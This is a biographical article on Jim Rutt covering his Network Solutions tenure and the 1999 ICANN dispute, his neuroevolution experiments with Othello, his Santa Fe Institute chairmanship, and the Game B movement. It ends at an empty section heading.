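# Jim Rutt: his career from Network Solutions to the Santa Fe Institute, Game B and The Jim Rutt Show

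## Business career, from early online services to the sale of Network Solutions (1975–2001)

Jim Rutt (December 11, 1953 – May 27, 2026) was an American technology executive who ran Network Solutions, the company that kept the master list of .com addresses, when VeriSign bought it in 2000. After leaving business, he wrote artificial intelligence programs as an independent researcher, chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and helped start Game B, a loose movement for a more cooperative social order. In his last years he hosted a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show. Much of this later work concerned complexity science, the study of systems whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts and is hard to predict from those parts alone. He was also long interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Rowson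 took Rutt's dates from the funeral home's notice (*Howdy on the other side*, 2026).

### Online services and Thomson

Nearly everything on record about Rutt's career before 1999 traces back to Rutt himself, who described it in an open letter to internet users that year. *Jim Rutt*, a biography on the website of George Mason University's Krasnow Institute, where he was a trustee, follows the letter closely, often word for word, so it does not independently confirm his account.

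Rutt earned a bachelor's degree in management from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1975. In 1980 he joined The Source, one of the first online services for consumers, where he worked on early versions of e-mail and bulletin boards. He also invented its "User Publishing" program, which let customers publish their own writing on the network. He later called this a precursor, "in some ways", of the personal website, though The Source was open only to subscribers, while the web is open to anyone.

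In the 1999 letter, Rutt wrote that he thought he had coined the term "snail mail" for paper post. He cited a January 1981 post on a bulletin board at The Source and invited anyone with an earlier example to come forward. Many accounts of his life credit him with the coinage outright, but the post can show only that he used the phrase by that date, not that he was the first.

He left The Source in 1982 to co-found Business Research Corporation, which sold online information to investors under Investext and other names. Two years later he co-founded a spin-off, First Call, to deliver stock analysts' research and earnings estimates electronically and almost in real time. The Thomson Corporation, a publishing group, bought both businesses in 1986.

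Rutt rejoined Thomson in 1992 and ran several of its business units. In 1994 he founded Thomson Labs, which worked on the internet, on software for handling human language and on ways of organising a company's knowledge. Thomson made him its first chief technology officer in 1997. Some biographies call his employer Thomson Reuters, but Thomson did not merge with Reuters until 2008, nine years after he left.

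Rutt wrote that by 1998 well over $2 billion of revenue came from electronic products at Thomson, which had made its living by "stamping ink on dead trees". The figure covers the whole corporation, so it gives an idea of the size of the change he worked on but doesn't measure his own part in it. In 1994, during his Thomson years, he came to see the present social order, which the Game B movement calls Game A, as unsustainable, according to the episode notes for Life Itself's interview *Jim Rutt*.

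### The dispute over .com

A domain name such as example.com stands in for the numerical address that computers use to find one another. A company called a registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com, and businesses called registrars sell those names to the public and enter them in the list. Many registrars can compete to sell .com names, but .com can have only one registry, because two master lists could assign the same name to different owners.

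When Rutt became chief executive in May 1999, Network Solutions was still the only registry and the only registrar for .com, .net and .org, though the first competing registrar opened the following month. The company had won the work in 1992 under a cooperative agreement with the US National Science Foundation. Rutt liked to point out that the business lost money for its first three years. As the web grew, the number of registered names rose from 627,000 at the end of 1996 to 6.5 million by September 1999, according to Network Solutions' *Form S-3 Registration Statement* (1999). Revenue rose from $19 million in 1996 to $94 million in 1998. Customers paid $70 to register a name for two years, the minimum term.

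The US government had meanwhile decided to open this market. In June 1998 the Commerce Department issued a policy known as the White Paper, which called for a private nonprofit to manage the domain name system, according to NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency. In October Network Solutions signed Amendment 11 to its agreement with the government, agreeing to build a shared system through which rival registrars could enter names in its registry, and to recognise the new nonprofit by signing a contract with it. The department recognised the nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), that November. The first rival, register.com, opened for business on June 7, 1999, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Domain name group comes under fire again*.

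The main obstacle was Network Solutions' refusal to sign a contract with ICANN that would make it an accredited registrar on the same terms as everyone else. The company's agreement with the government was due to expire on September 30, 2000, and the two sides disagreed about what would happen then. Andrew Pincus, the Commerce Department's general counsel, understood the company to believe that it could then charge whatever it liked for entry to the registry. In that case, rival registrars' survival would have depended on a price set by their largest competitor.

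### Rutt's case

Rutt's open letter to "Fellow Netizens" went out in June, about a month after he started. He introduced himself as a user of online services since 1980 and an early member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, rather than "a suit". He conceded that Network Solutions had perhaps not reached out to internet users as it might have. He promised to appoint an internet ombudsman, with access to his office at any time, who would tell him when the company's plans threatened internet users' values.

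In the rest of the letter, Rutt made a short political argument that the internet had flourished because its users combined almost total freedom with voluntary cooperation. People adopted the technical standards that worked and ignored the others, however official. His example was OSI, a set of networking standards that never caught on despite institutional backing. A few common rules were still necessary: shared protocols, unique numerical addresses and some way to avoid collisions between names. He wanted as few as possible, and they "should always be about technical issues", never about what people used the internet for. If society needed more than that, elected legislators should pass laws and courts should review them, because "authority that is unaccountable is dangerous", however well intended.

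Rutt did not name ICANN, but readers almost certainly understood that he meant it, because its unelected board was writing rules for domain names at the time. But his argument applies just as well to Network Solutions, whose directors were also unelected and set terms for millions of users. At a hearing the following month, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *Domain Name System Privatization* (1999), Democratic congressman Ron Klink complained that the company had imposed its two-year minimum and a large penalty for switching registrars without asking the industry.

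His next letter was about seats on the Names Council, which ICANN had set up to develop policy on domain names, with three representatives from each of seven groups. Network Solutions was the only member of the group for registries of general endings such as .com. In May ICANN's board asked the company to give up two of its three seats and warned that it would otherwise change the bylaws. The company instead submitted three names on June 11 in *Letter from Don Telage (NSI) to ICANN* (Telage, 1999), and ICANN rejected them the same day.

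In *Letter from Jim Rutt (NSI) to ICANN*, Rutt (1999) replied on July 1 that the company had meant to lend its spare seats temporarily to groups that had none, including individual domain name owners. He called this "a sincere and reasoned proposal" and said he was greatly disappointed. He then used the company's right under the existing bylaws to name three people of its own: a senior vice president and two outside lawyers.

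ICANN's interim president replied eight days later. In *Letter from Mike Roberts (ICANN) to Jim Rutt (NSI)*, Roberts (1999) noted that one company would be choosing a seventh of the council, and that people at ICANN's public meeting in Berlin had opposed this almost unanimously. He proposed a new bylaw under which no group could have more representatives than it had members. The text of the rules supported Rutt, though Roberts had the better argument about their purpose. But his remedy illustrated Rutt's larger worry, because an unelected board was rewriting its bylaws to settle a dispute with the company it hoped to bind by contract.

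On July 22 Rutt testified before the House subcommittee. ICANN, he told its members, was "off-track", and he gave five reasons:

- It had tried to charge registrars $1 a year for every name in .com, .net and .org, and for names under no other ending.
- Its board met in private.
- Its accreditation contract would let it put a registrar out of business on 15 days' notice.
- It was trying to set the terms of contracts between registrars and their customers.
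- It was making policy before it had any elected directors.

### ICANN's answer, and the company's critics

Esther Dyson, ICANN's interim chairman, had already argued the opposite in a letter to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, *Esther Dyson's Response to Ralph Nader's Questions* (Dyson, 1999). She wrote that ICANN governed only "the plumbing, not the people", and that the White Paper had told its initial board to settle certain policies because competition could not begin without them. The $1 fee would only cover ICANN's costs, she argued, and competition would save customers far more. She accused Network Solutions of paying and encouraging others to obstruct ICANN so that it could keep its monopoly a little longer. The company "uses the language of democracy", she wrote, because a plea for monopoly would persuade nobody. She added that it made rival registrars sign secrecy agreements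 so onerous that many who wished to compete could not.

Some of this has support from outside ICANN. The journalist Nick Patience, who covered the hearing, reported that the committee held it largely because Network Solutions had persuaded conservative lobbying groups to press for it.

Rutt's complaints about the fee and the closed meetings had merit, and ICANN had suspended both practices by the time he testified, after an inquiry by the committee's Republican chairman and advice from the Commerce Department. But his complaint about 15 days' notice left out safeguards for registrars. ICANN could end an accreditation only for listed causes, such as bankruptcy or a breach that the registrar failed to fix, and a registrar could take a dispute over renewal to neutral arbitration that was binding on ICANN.

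Rutt struggled with some of the questions. Klink asked him to name the people ICANN had failed to consult, and Rutt had to promise to answer later. Bart Stupak, another Democrat, asked whether the government's agreement with ICANN was final. Rutt turned to his lawyer and promised an answer the next day. Diana DeGette, also a Democrat, asked who owned the database of registered names. Pincus thought the rights belonged to the government, Dyson thought the database was public property, and Rutt claimed it for Network Solutions under the cooperative agreement.

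Rutt also denied that the company was a monopoly. He told the subcommittee that there were 248 other registries around the world, and that at least 80 of them would sell to any American customer. A business could indeed have registered under another country's ending, but that did not help one that wanted a .com address, and the demand was for .com. Even after the first rivals had opened, Network Solutions reported to investors that its own registrar accounted for about 97% of registrations in .com, .net, .org and .edu at the end of September 1999.

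Klink pressed Rutt on why the company would settle when every month of delay brought in more money. Rutt replied that he had not taken the job to "run border wars with lawyers", and that new internet businesses would be worth more than anything the company gave up. Events over the next few months partly support his answer. In August Network Solutions put its registry and registrar under separate managers, each with its own profit and loss account (Network Solutions, 1999), and a settlement followed in September.

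### The November 1999 agreements

NTIA's *Fact Sheet* (1999) lists five agreements. Two were new or revised contracts between ICANN and the industry, one for the registry and one for registrars. A third was a licence for all registrars to use the shared registration system. The other two amended the government's existing arrangements with Network Solutions and with ICANN. After 30 days of public comment, ICANN (1999) recorded its board's approval on November 4, and the parties entered into the agreements on November 10. The main changes for Network Solutions were these:

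| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to ICANN | No contract | Recognises ICANN and follows its consensus policies |
| Accreditation as a registrar | Had not applied | Accredited until November 2004, with a right to renew |
| Registry for .com, .net and .org | Agreement due to expire in September 2000 | Exclusive until November 2003, or November 2007 if the registry and registrar had separate owners by May 2001 |
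| Registry's charge to registrars | $9 per name per year | $6 from January 2000 |
| Sale to the public | Two-year minimum at Network Solutions | Terms of up to 10 years, with each registrar free to set its price |
| Funding of ICANN | Opposed the $1 fee | Pays its share if ICANN apportions fees equitably |

Network Solutions accepted ICANN's authority and accreditation, which the two had disputed all summer. But the settlement protected the company from losing the registry to competitive bidding for at least four years. Pincus had told Congress that the government could open the registry to bids if talks failed. The registry held about 6.75 million names that September and was growing fast. At $6 a name, that comes to about $40 million a year. Consensus policies were also close to what Rutt had asked for in July, when he proposed that ICANN's rules should bind a registry only if they had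 demonstrable support.

The Krasnow Institute's biography says Rutt "led the resolution" of these long-standing issues. He was the company's public voice on them, and in Network Solutions (1999) he welcomed the agreements as "both a beginning and an end". But the settlement had three parties, and the threat of rebidding gave the Commerce Department considerable influence over the outcome.

### The sale to VeriSign

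With its position secure, Network Solutions filed plans on December 22, 1999, for an offering of 7.73 million shares. Its former parent, the government contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), still owned about 44% of the company and was to sell 6.7 million shares. Managers were to sell 30,000, and Network Solutions was to issue 1 million new ones. This was therefore mainly a secondary offering, in which existing owners sell their shares and keep the proceeds. At the December 20 share price of about $259, the whole offering would have raised $2 billion. That fits the $2.1 billion in the Krasnow Institute's biography, though the large majority of the money would have gone to SAIC.

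At that price, the whole company was worth about $8.8 billion. In March 2000, VeriSign, a California company that sold digital certificates that prove a website's identity, agreed to buy it for roughly twice that amount.

Sources differ on how much VeriSign paid for Network Solutions. The W. P. Carey School's *Master of the domains* gives a reported $15 billion and notes that some accounts put it at $21 billion. Life Itself also gives $15 billion, and the Krasnow Institute gives $17 billion. The most likely reason for the difference is that VeriSign paid in its own shares, exchanged for Network Solutions stock at an agreed ratio, so the deal's dollar value depends on which day's VeriSign share price is used. Technology shares rose and fell steeply in the spring of 2000, so a total calculated at the announcement could differ by billions from one calculated a few days later, or at closing in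 June. Network Solutions shareholders received stock rather than cash, and those who kept it were still exposed to the crash in technology shares that had begun that spring.

In 2003 VeriSign sold 85% of Network Solutions to investors for $100 million. The drop from the earlier price of $15 billion partly reflected a loss in value, but the 2003 sale also covered less of the business. VeriSign kept the .com registry, which collected an annual fee on every name, and sold the registrar, which by then faced the competition that Rutt had told Congress he welcomed. The registrar had coped poorly. Champ Mitchell, who became chief executive that year, recalled that callers to customer service waited two and a half hours on average and that the company still listed 4 million names whose holders did not pay. Mitchell dismissed all 400 customer service staff, cut the workforce by 70% before rebuilding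 part of it, and moved the business towards websites and e-mail for small firms. He said the company later earned a net margin above 30%.

Rutt had left well before then. The Krasnow Institute dates his retirement to April 2001, while other biographies say he stepped down from VeriSign in March. That April, The New York Times profiled him under a headline that called him an internet "bad boy". Life Itself attributes the label to a reputation for "creative mischief". It stayed with him for the rest of his life, and The Whirl's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026) repeated it after his death. He retired at 47 and spent the first part of his retirement writing AI programs.

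## Complexity research, evolved neural networks and the Santa Fe Institute (2001 onward)

The first of those programs evolved players for the board game Othello. Rutt had read about evolutionary algorithms for a couple of years but had never built one. He told the AI researcher Ken Stanley on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 137*) that the hair on the back of his neck stood up when his players started getting better on their own. He gave no figures for how well they played.

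### How the program worked

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Most networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program compares the network's answer with the right one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to find the weights, and sometimes to decide which connections to include.

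Rutt's program did this with a genetic algorithm, a method developed by the computer scientist John Holland. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The program creates a population of genomes, each a string of random numbers.
2. An interpreter turns each string into a network with its own weights and wiring.
3. Each network plays games, and its results become its score.
4. The program selects the better strings as parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents' strings, and mutation changes a few numbers at random.
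5. The offspring replace weaker strings, and the cycle starts again.

This approach suits board games because nobody has to know the right move in each position. Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, pointed out that ordinary training needs that knowledge, while a game supplies only a final result. Evolution can score a whole network by whether it wins. (Later programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, found ways to train networks by gradient descent from game results too.)

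Rutt said he got a basic genetic algorithm running in about two hours, most of it spent fixing his own mistakes. He suspected that the field got little respect partly because the core program was so easy to write. Deciding how to represent a network as a string is harder, and for that he borrowed a scheme he credited to Brad Fullmer and David Moriarty of the University of Texas.

### Marker-based encoding

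In *Using Marker-Based Genetic Encoding Of Neural Networks To Evolve Finite-State Behaviour*, Fullmer and Miikkulainen (1991) based their encoding loosely on DNA, where certain sequences mark the start and end of the instructions for a protein. They used it to evolve simulated creatures that had to explore and tell objects apart. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995) adapted the encoding to Othello.

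In their version, a genome is a string of whole numbers from −128 to 127. Ignoring its sign, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 25 marks the start of a unit, and one that leaves a remainder of 2 marks the end. The numbers in between describe one hidden unit, meaning a unit that sits between the network's inputs and outputs. First come its label and starting value, then its connections, with three numbers for each:

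- The key is positive for a connection to the input or output layer, and negative for a connection from another hidden unit.
- The label identifies the unit at the other end. With a positive key, a positive label means an input and a negative label means an output.
- The weight sets the connection's strength.

The following genome is an invented illustration, far shorter than a real one: 26, 10, 0, 40, 7, 3, 60, −3, 5, 35, −4, 4, 27.

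| Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 26 | Start of a hidden unit |
| 10, 0 | The unit's label is 10 and its starting value is 0 |
| 40, 7, 3 | Connection from input 7, with weight 3 |
| 60, −3, 5 | Connection to the output for square 3, with weight 5 |
| 35, −4, 4 | Connection to the output for square 4, with weight 4 |
| 27 | End of the unit |

Suppose input 7 is on, with a value of 1, and squares 3 and 4 are the only legal moves. Without the function that networks usually apply to each unit's total, the hidden unit's value is 1 × 3 = 3. The output for square 3 is 3 × 5 = 15, and for square 4 it is 3 × 4 = 12. The program plays the legal move with the highest output, so it plays square 3.

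If a mutation adds 5 to the last weight, turning 4 into 9, the output for square 4 rises to 3 × 9 = 27, and the program plays square 4. If that move tends to win more games, the changed genome is more likely to become a parent. A mutation can also alter the wiring. Changing the 7 to an 8, for example, would connect the unit to a different input.

Evolution can therefore change the number of units and their connections as well as the weights. Rutt told Stanley that, with his limited computing power, his networks learned much faster when he also evolved the wiring than when he connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

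A unit's description also works anywhere in the string. Two units that work well together can therefore sit side by side, where crossover is less likely to separate them. The stretches between one unit's end marker and the next start marker do nothing, but a mutation can bring them into use by creating a new marker. The Neural Networks Research Group, the Texas laboratory behind the method, says on its page *Marker-Based Encoding of Neural Networks* that this freedom allows "drastic exploration" of possible networks.

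### What the Texas networks learned

Moriarty and Miikkulainen's experiment gives the best idea of what a program like Rutt's could achieve, though his settings and results may have differed. They evolved 50 networks at a time, each from a genome of 5,000 numbers. Two inputs for each of the board's 64 squares showed which player, if either, held it, and one output for each square rated a move there. In every generation, the best 12 networks produced 24 offspring, which replaced the worst networks. The networks chose each move from the current board alone, without looking ahead.

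The networks first played against an opponent that moved at random. Within 100 generations the best of them won 97% of their games by taking edges and corners, much as human beginners do. The researchers then set the same population against a conventional program that searched three moves ahead. The networks did badly at first, but after 2,000 generations the best were winning 70% of their games.

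By then they had switched to holding few discs for most of the game and leaving the opponent few legal moves, until it had to give up a corner, which can never be retaken. Othello players call this a mobility strategy. People find it hard to learn, and many believe that players discovered it only once, in Japan, before it spread abroad. One of the networks used it to beat the researchers by 48 discs to 16.

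The result is impressive because nobody programmed the strategy, but the researchers had deliberately left mobility out of the opponent's evaluation of the board to give the networks a weakness to exploit. The 70% figure therefore shows that evolution could find and exploit a weakness in a particular opponent. It is little evidence of how the networks would have done against a strong Othello program.

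### Rutt and Stanley on the value of evolution

Rutt used to call neuroevolution "the weakest of all methods", though he thought it could make some progress on almost any problem. In AI, a weak method is traditionally one that assumes little about the problem, which makes it widely applicable but often inefficient. Rutt probably meant the word in that sense, since he also called neuroevolution remarkably powerful for anyone willing to use enough computation.

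Stanley was interested in how natural evolution had produced something as complex as a brain from almost nothing, without guidance, while continuing to produce new forms of life. He thought that judging neuroevolution as a way to optimise networks missed its purpose. He conceded that evolution faces "an uphill battle" against gradient descent if the task is to find good weights.

He had tried to capture part of that process in NEAT, a neuroevolution method he developed around 2000 as a graduate student under Risto Miikkulainen. Earlier methods struggled with crossover because there is no obvious way to line up two networks with different wiring. NEAT tags each new connection when it first appears. Networks that inherit the connection also inherit its tag, so the program can match the connections they share.

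The tags also let NEAT sort networks into species whose members compete mainly with one another. A network that has just gained a connection often performs worse at first, and competing within a species gives it time to improve, so networks can grow more complex over many generations. But NEAT adds only one connection at a time. Stanley put the number in a human brain at 100 trillion, and adding that many would take about three million years even at one a second.

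Rutt shared Stanley's fascination with complexity. He argued that evolution had already turned "pond scum" into intelligent life, so it made sense to try repeating the process on a computer. Stanley agreed that the example was inspiring, but doubted that today's algorithms would produce a human brain even if they ran for as many generations as nature had. He thought researchers' understanding was still incomplete. The natural example proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that people know how to program the process or have the computing power to run it.

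Rutt also complained to Stanley that almost all deep learning used fully connected networks, which he called "a coward's way out" because they were easy to build but wasted computation. This was too sweeping, since convolutional networks, long the standard for images, connect each unit to only a small patch of the layer below. Stanley cited them among the advances in wiring that had moved the field forward, which supports Rutt's view that wiring matters, although those advances were designed by people rather than evolved.

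Neuroevolution is a much smaller field than mainstream deep learning, which relies on gradient descent, but researchers still work on it. The Neural Networks Research Group lists a 2025 MIT Press book by Sebastian Risi, David Ha, Yujin Tang and Miikkulainen, subtitled *Harnessing Creativity in AI Model Design*.

### Holland and the problem of building blocks

Rutt called Holland a dear friend. He was especially interested in how evolution could form reusable building blocks by itself and then combine them into larger structures. Rutt said this problem occupied Holland for the last 20 years of his life, but that Holland never found a principled solution.

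He also remembered a method from Texas that evolved building blocks at one level and combinations of them at another, though he had forgotten its name. He was probably thinking of SANE, which Richards and colleagues used for the board game Go. SANE keeps one population of single units and another of "blueprints" that list which units to join into a network. A blueprint's score is its network's result, and a unit's score is the average result of the networks it takes part in. Within a few hundred generations, the method evolved networks that could beat a simple computer opponent on a small 9 × 9 board.

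Rutt thought such methods had never gone anywhere. Stanley doubted that programmers should impose levels in advance, and preferred to set conditions under which modules would form naturally. If long connections are penalized, for example, most connections stay short, and the network tends to divide into local clusters.

### The Santa Fe Institute

Rutt and Holland were colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute. A group of scientists, most of them from Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the institute in 1984 to study complex systems without the boundaries between university departments. It has no tenured posts, and its small resident faculty is supplemented by a larger group of researchers based elsewhere.

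From 2002 to 2004 Rutt was a researcher in residence at the Santa Fe Institute. According to the Krasnow Institute, he studied financial markets and evolutionary AI. His memorial page at Virginia Tech also lists social simulations and agent-based models. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals, such as traders, each follow simple rules, and researchers look for patterns, such as bubbles and crashes, that arise from their interactions. Rutt remained interested in markets, and The Whirl recalled him explaining why so much of what moves a market is "fancy noise".

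He then joined the institute's board of trustees and became its chairman. Some accounts give his term as 2009 to 2012, while Virginia Tech gives 2010 as the year of his election. The trustees govern the institute, and its president runs it. For most or all of Rutt's term the president was Jerry Sabloff, who took over from the physicist Geoffrey West in 2009.

A chairman of the Santa Fe Institute can influence its direction by recruiting trustees and securing resources. The institute credits James Pelkey, an earlier chairman, in a tribute to him, with helping to acquire its campus and bringing several people onto the board. Rutt's biographies list his title but none of his decisions as chairman, so we can't credit him with the institute's scientific work in those years based on them.

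His own research is also hard to assess. After serving as chairman, he was a research fellow working on evolutionary AI and the scientific study of consciousness. The description of Simplifying Complexity's podcast interview *In conversation with Jim Rutt* (2025) credits his career with contributing to "groundbreaking research in genetic algorithms and market simulations", but names no findings. His biographies list no research papers. Rutt was more modest with Stanley, calling himself an amateur who watched deep learning from the outside. He did help bring researchers together, and recalled that the institute had hosted Miikkulainen at a three-day workshop on evolutionary computing.

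During Rutt's retirement, the governor of New Mexico also appointed him to the State Investment Council. According to Virginia Tech, the council managed a permanent endowment of $20.5 billion, and the state's permanent funds provided more than $800 million a year for schools and taxpayers.

### What complexity science meant to Rutt

Rutt considered the complexity point of view one of the most important insights of his life. At 14, he said, he had been a "naive Newtonian" who thought that anyone who knew the position and motion of every particle could predict the future forever. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, he credited his ten years at Santa Fe and the last part of his business career with changing his mind. He came to believe that people greatly overestimate how much they know and how far they can control events.

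One of his reasons was emergence, in which a system of many parts shows patterns or abilities that no single part has. Knowing the rules for each trader in a market, for instance, doesn't make it obvious when prices will crash. Another was deterministic chaos, in which a system follows exact rules but tiny differences at the start grow quickly. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, after 20 steps it is as large as the thing being measured. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten steps of useful prediction.

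Rutt considered his teenage view completely wrong, but chaos alone does not refute it. A being with perfect knowledge of a chaotic system could still predict its future, because the rules leave nothing to chance. People cannot make such predictions because their measurements always contain some error. This limit is enough to support the humility Rutt drew from chaos, which later shaped his thinking about [how to change society](#) through Game B.

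### Chip design, a mobile game and film scripts

Rutt also chaired Analog Design Automation, an Ottawa company, until the chip-design software firm Synopsys bought it in 2004. The Krasnow Institute describes the Ottawa company's product as software that automated the design of analog and mixed-signal chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio waves. Designers of these chips have to balance conflicting goals, such as speed and low power use, and evolutionary search can suit that kind of problem. A connection with Rutt's own AI work is plausible but unconfirmed, because the institute does not explain how the software searched for designs. The institute also calls him one of the thinkers behind BigChainDB, a blockchain database, without saying what he contributed.

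In 2021 Rutt released Network Wars, a mobile strategy game. The player and several computer opponents fight over a network of nodes, each holding armies. Electron Dance, a games criticism site, counts three opponents, while the App Store's *Network WARS* page lists four. The only move is to attack a neighbouring node. A series of coin flips settles each battle, and the loser of each flip loses an army. A successful attacker leaves one army behind and moves the rest forward. At the end of a turn, a player receives one new army for each node in their largest connected group. The first to hold 24 nodes wins.

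The game designer Frank Lantz worked out that the computer opponents appear to attack only nodes with fewer armies than their own. This rule makes the game more interesting to play. Every attack leaves behind a weak node, which may draw an opponent's attack, but a player can also use weak nodes to steer the opponents into fighting each other. As in the systems Rutt studied, a few simple rules produce situations that are hard to foresee.

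When Lantz suggested that some levels might be impossible to win, Rutt replied that he had never found one. All players get the same levels and dice rolls, so a solution that worked for Rutt would work for anyone. But as the developer, Rutt could replay a level he had lost, which ordinary players cannot do. His experience shows that the levels he tried were winnable, but not that a player could reasonably be expected to win them on the first attempt.

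Rutt later turned to large language models. On June 1, 2023, The Jim Rutt Show (2023) linked to his essay on ScriptHelper-001, an experimental program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help write film scripts. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 188*, recorded during that year's Hollywood writers' strike, he said the program would certainly make a writer faster and might make one better. He expected people to remain involved for a long time, perhaps decades.

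His estimates of the time saved varied widely. In that episode he suggested that writers might become three times as productive, as he thought programmers already had. The description of The Vance Crowe Podcast's *The Future Of A.I. With Jim Rutt* gives his estimate for a mid-grade, semi-professional screenplay as 20 hours with ChatGPT, against 500 for a person working alone, a 25-fold difference. Neither figure came from a controlled test. Rutt also said that the industry might end up with a third as many writers if their productivity tripled, since audiences probably had no use for three times as many films and shows.

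## Game B, the proposal for a different social order (2012 onward)

Rutt believed that nobody can control a complex system, but he set out to help replace one. He traced the idea for Game B to about 1994, when he was a senior executive at Thomson. He first concluded that exponential growth on a finite planet could not last. (An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 19 times as large after a century.) He then came to blame the economic system for driving that growth. He recalled on his podcast that he blamed advertising in particular, because it creates needs and status hierarchies. On another podcast, Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, he said that he had also noticed a widening wealth gap and weakening communities, but had no remedy yet.

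### The founding group

Rutt studied how money, finance and business fit together in 2007 and 2008, according to Life Itself's interview. Around 2008, after a trustees' meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, he talked for three or four hours with Jordan Hall, a new trustee and technology entrepreneur, and they found that they saw society's problems in much the same way. They kept talking, and in 2012 Rutt wrote a paper of about 65 pages. He described it to Denizen as a "brain dump" of problems and possible solutions. America2's *Part Six*, an article based on a September 2025 interview with Rutt, describes it as a design for a new US monetary system. It was probably both, since Rutt said everyone who joined him agreed with its section on money. Hall read it first and suggested bringing in the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein.

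The group met in Staunton, Virginia. Rutt told Denizen that the first meeting was in September 2012, while America2 puts it in 2013. The earlier date is more likely, because Rutt also remembered launching the group's first project in late 2012, though both dates rest on his memory. In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building* (Laurenson, 2026), the writer Lydia Laurenson recalls meeting him at a Game B dinner in 2013, so the community existed by then.

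That first project was a political party, the Emancipation Party. Eight or nine people attended the first meeting, and within months the party had 25 or 30 core members and a platform of ten reforms. These included a "citizenship wage" paid to everyone, a new monetary system and an end to the drug war. The party asked members to pay dues, and younger people suspected a scam. Rutt later thought the founders had been naive to expect ten reforms to fix society without deeper social change.

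Hall had coined the terms Game A, for the present order, and Game B, for its replacement. He first drew Game B on the whiteboard as a ramp that would lead people into the party. As interest in the party faded, the ramp became the main project, and the entrepreneur Thor Muller suggested calling it Game B.

By 2013 the group had split between those who wanted to redesign institutions and those who thought people had to change themselves first. Rutt leaned towards institutions, while Hall found the quarrel frustrating because he thought both sides had a point. The online community, which had at most about 100 members, broke down in what Rutt called "rancor and argument". In January 2014 he declared "spore mode", in which members would disperse with what they had learned and perhaps start again when conditions improved.

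Hall developed the theory in San Diego with Daniel Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry. Weinstein revived public interest in Game B when he discussed it on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2017. People searching for it found a Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for the original members. The group, which had been getting about one post a month, grew to several thousand members, with some 20 subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education. In 2020, Weinstein promoted a bipartisan presidential ticket called Unity 2020.

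### Why people can't leave Game A one at a time

The movement sees Game A as driven by rivalry and growth. If a company stops advertising because it thinks advertising is harmful, its competitors take its customers and may put it out of business, while the total amount of advertising hardly changes. Countries face the same problem with weapons, since each would be better off if all of them stopped building weapons, but a country that stops alone loses.

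Hall explained the origin of this trap with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People who meet only once therefore have reason to defect. If they expect to meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because each can punish a defection next time.

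Hall and Rutt thought this kept small societies cooperative. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that forager groups seldom exceeded about 150 people, and proposed that nobody can keep track of many more relationships than that. Beyond this size, Hall argued, people increasingly deal with strangers, and cooperation gives way to defection. Agricultural societies solved the problem with formal hierarchies, which let them grow far larger and overpower their forager neighbours. But they had to compete with other hierarchies, in an arms race that Hall believes always ends in collapse.

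Researchers dispute the figure of 150, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that reputation works less well in larger groups. Hall's account is also too simple. Repeated meetings make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it, and in large societies courts, contracts and credit records substitute for personal memory, letting strangers cooperate every day. Game A's rivalry is therefore most dangerous where such institutions are weak, as they are between countries.

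Rutt wanted technology and culture to keep developing, but he thought Americans would have to cut what they take from the earth by 80%, and Europeans by perhaps 60%. He told Denizen that phones could go on improving without harming nature at all. That was an exaggeration, since making chips takes energy, water and mined materials.

### Five possible futures

In an essay on Medium, Rutt called Game B "the fifth attractor". An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble in a bowl settles at the bottom. Rowson lists the other four:

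- neofeudalism
- neofascism
- religious fundamentalism
- collapse, whether environmental or from within, by which Rowson thinks Rutt meant financial collapse

These five attractors are scenarios that Rutt chose by judgement. Mathematicians can work out a system's attractors from its equations, but nobody has such equations for a civilisation. He left out a sixth possibility, in which the present order reforms enough to survive. Rutt himself gave an example of such reform when he told Denizen that Game A would adopt the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of mining new ones, "because it's a good strategy".

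### Communities with membranes

Rutt's preferred route began with settlements he called Proto-Bs, each with between 150 and 1,500 residents. A Proto-B would have a "membrane", a set of rules about which people, goods and messages may enter or leave. The word comes from biology, where a cell's membrane lets in what the cell needs and keeps out much of what would harm it.

The communities would try different arrangements. One might share all income equally, another part of it and a third none. They would still buy some things from Game A. For example, a settlement could provide basic health care itself and use outside hospitals for the rest until several settlements could insure their members together. In a November episode of The Jim Rutt Show (2019), Rutt and Hall discussed "parasitizing Game A".

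Rutt said this network distinguished Proto-Bs from ecovillages, which he saw as one-offs. He wanted Proto-Bs to agree from the start on rules for trade and migration, and perhaps on a shared currency. His model was the internet, where a simple common protocol lets very different networks exchange data. He had praised the same kind of voluntary cooperation in his 1999 letter to internet users. Successful arrangements would spread as people moved and copied them, while others would die out. Eventually the network might be large enough to count as an early Game B.

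### Dividend Money

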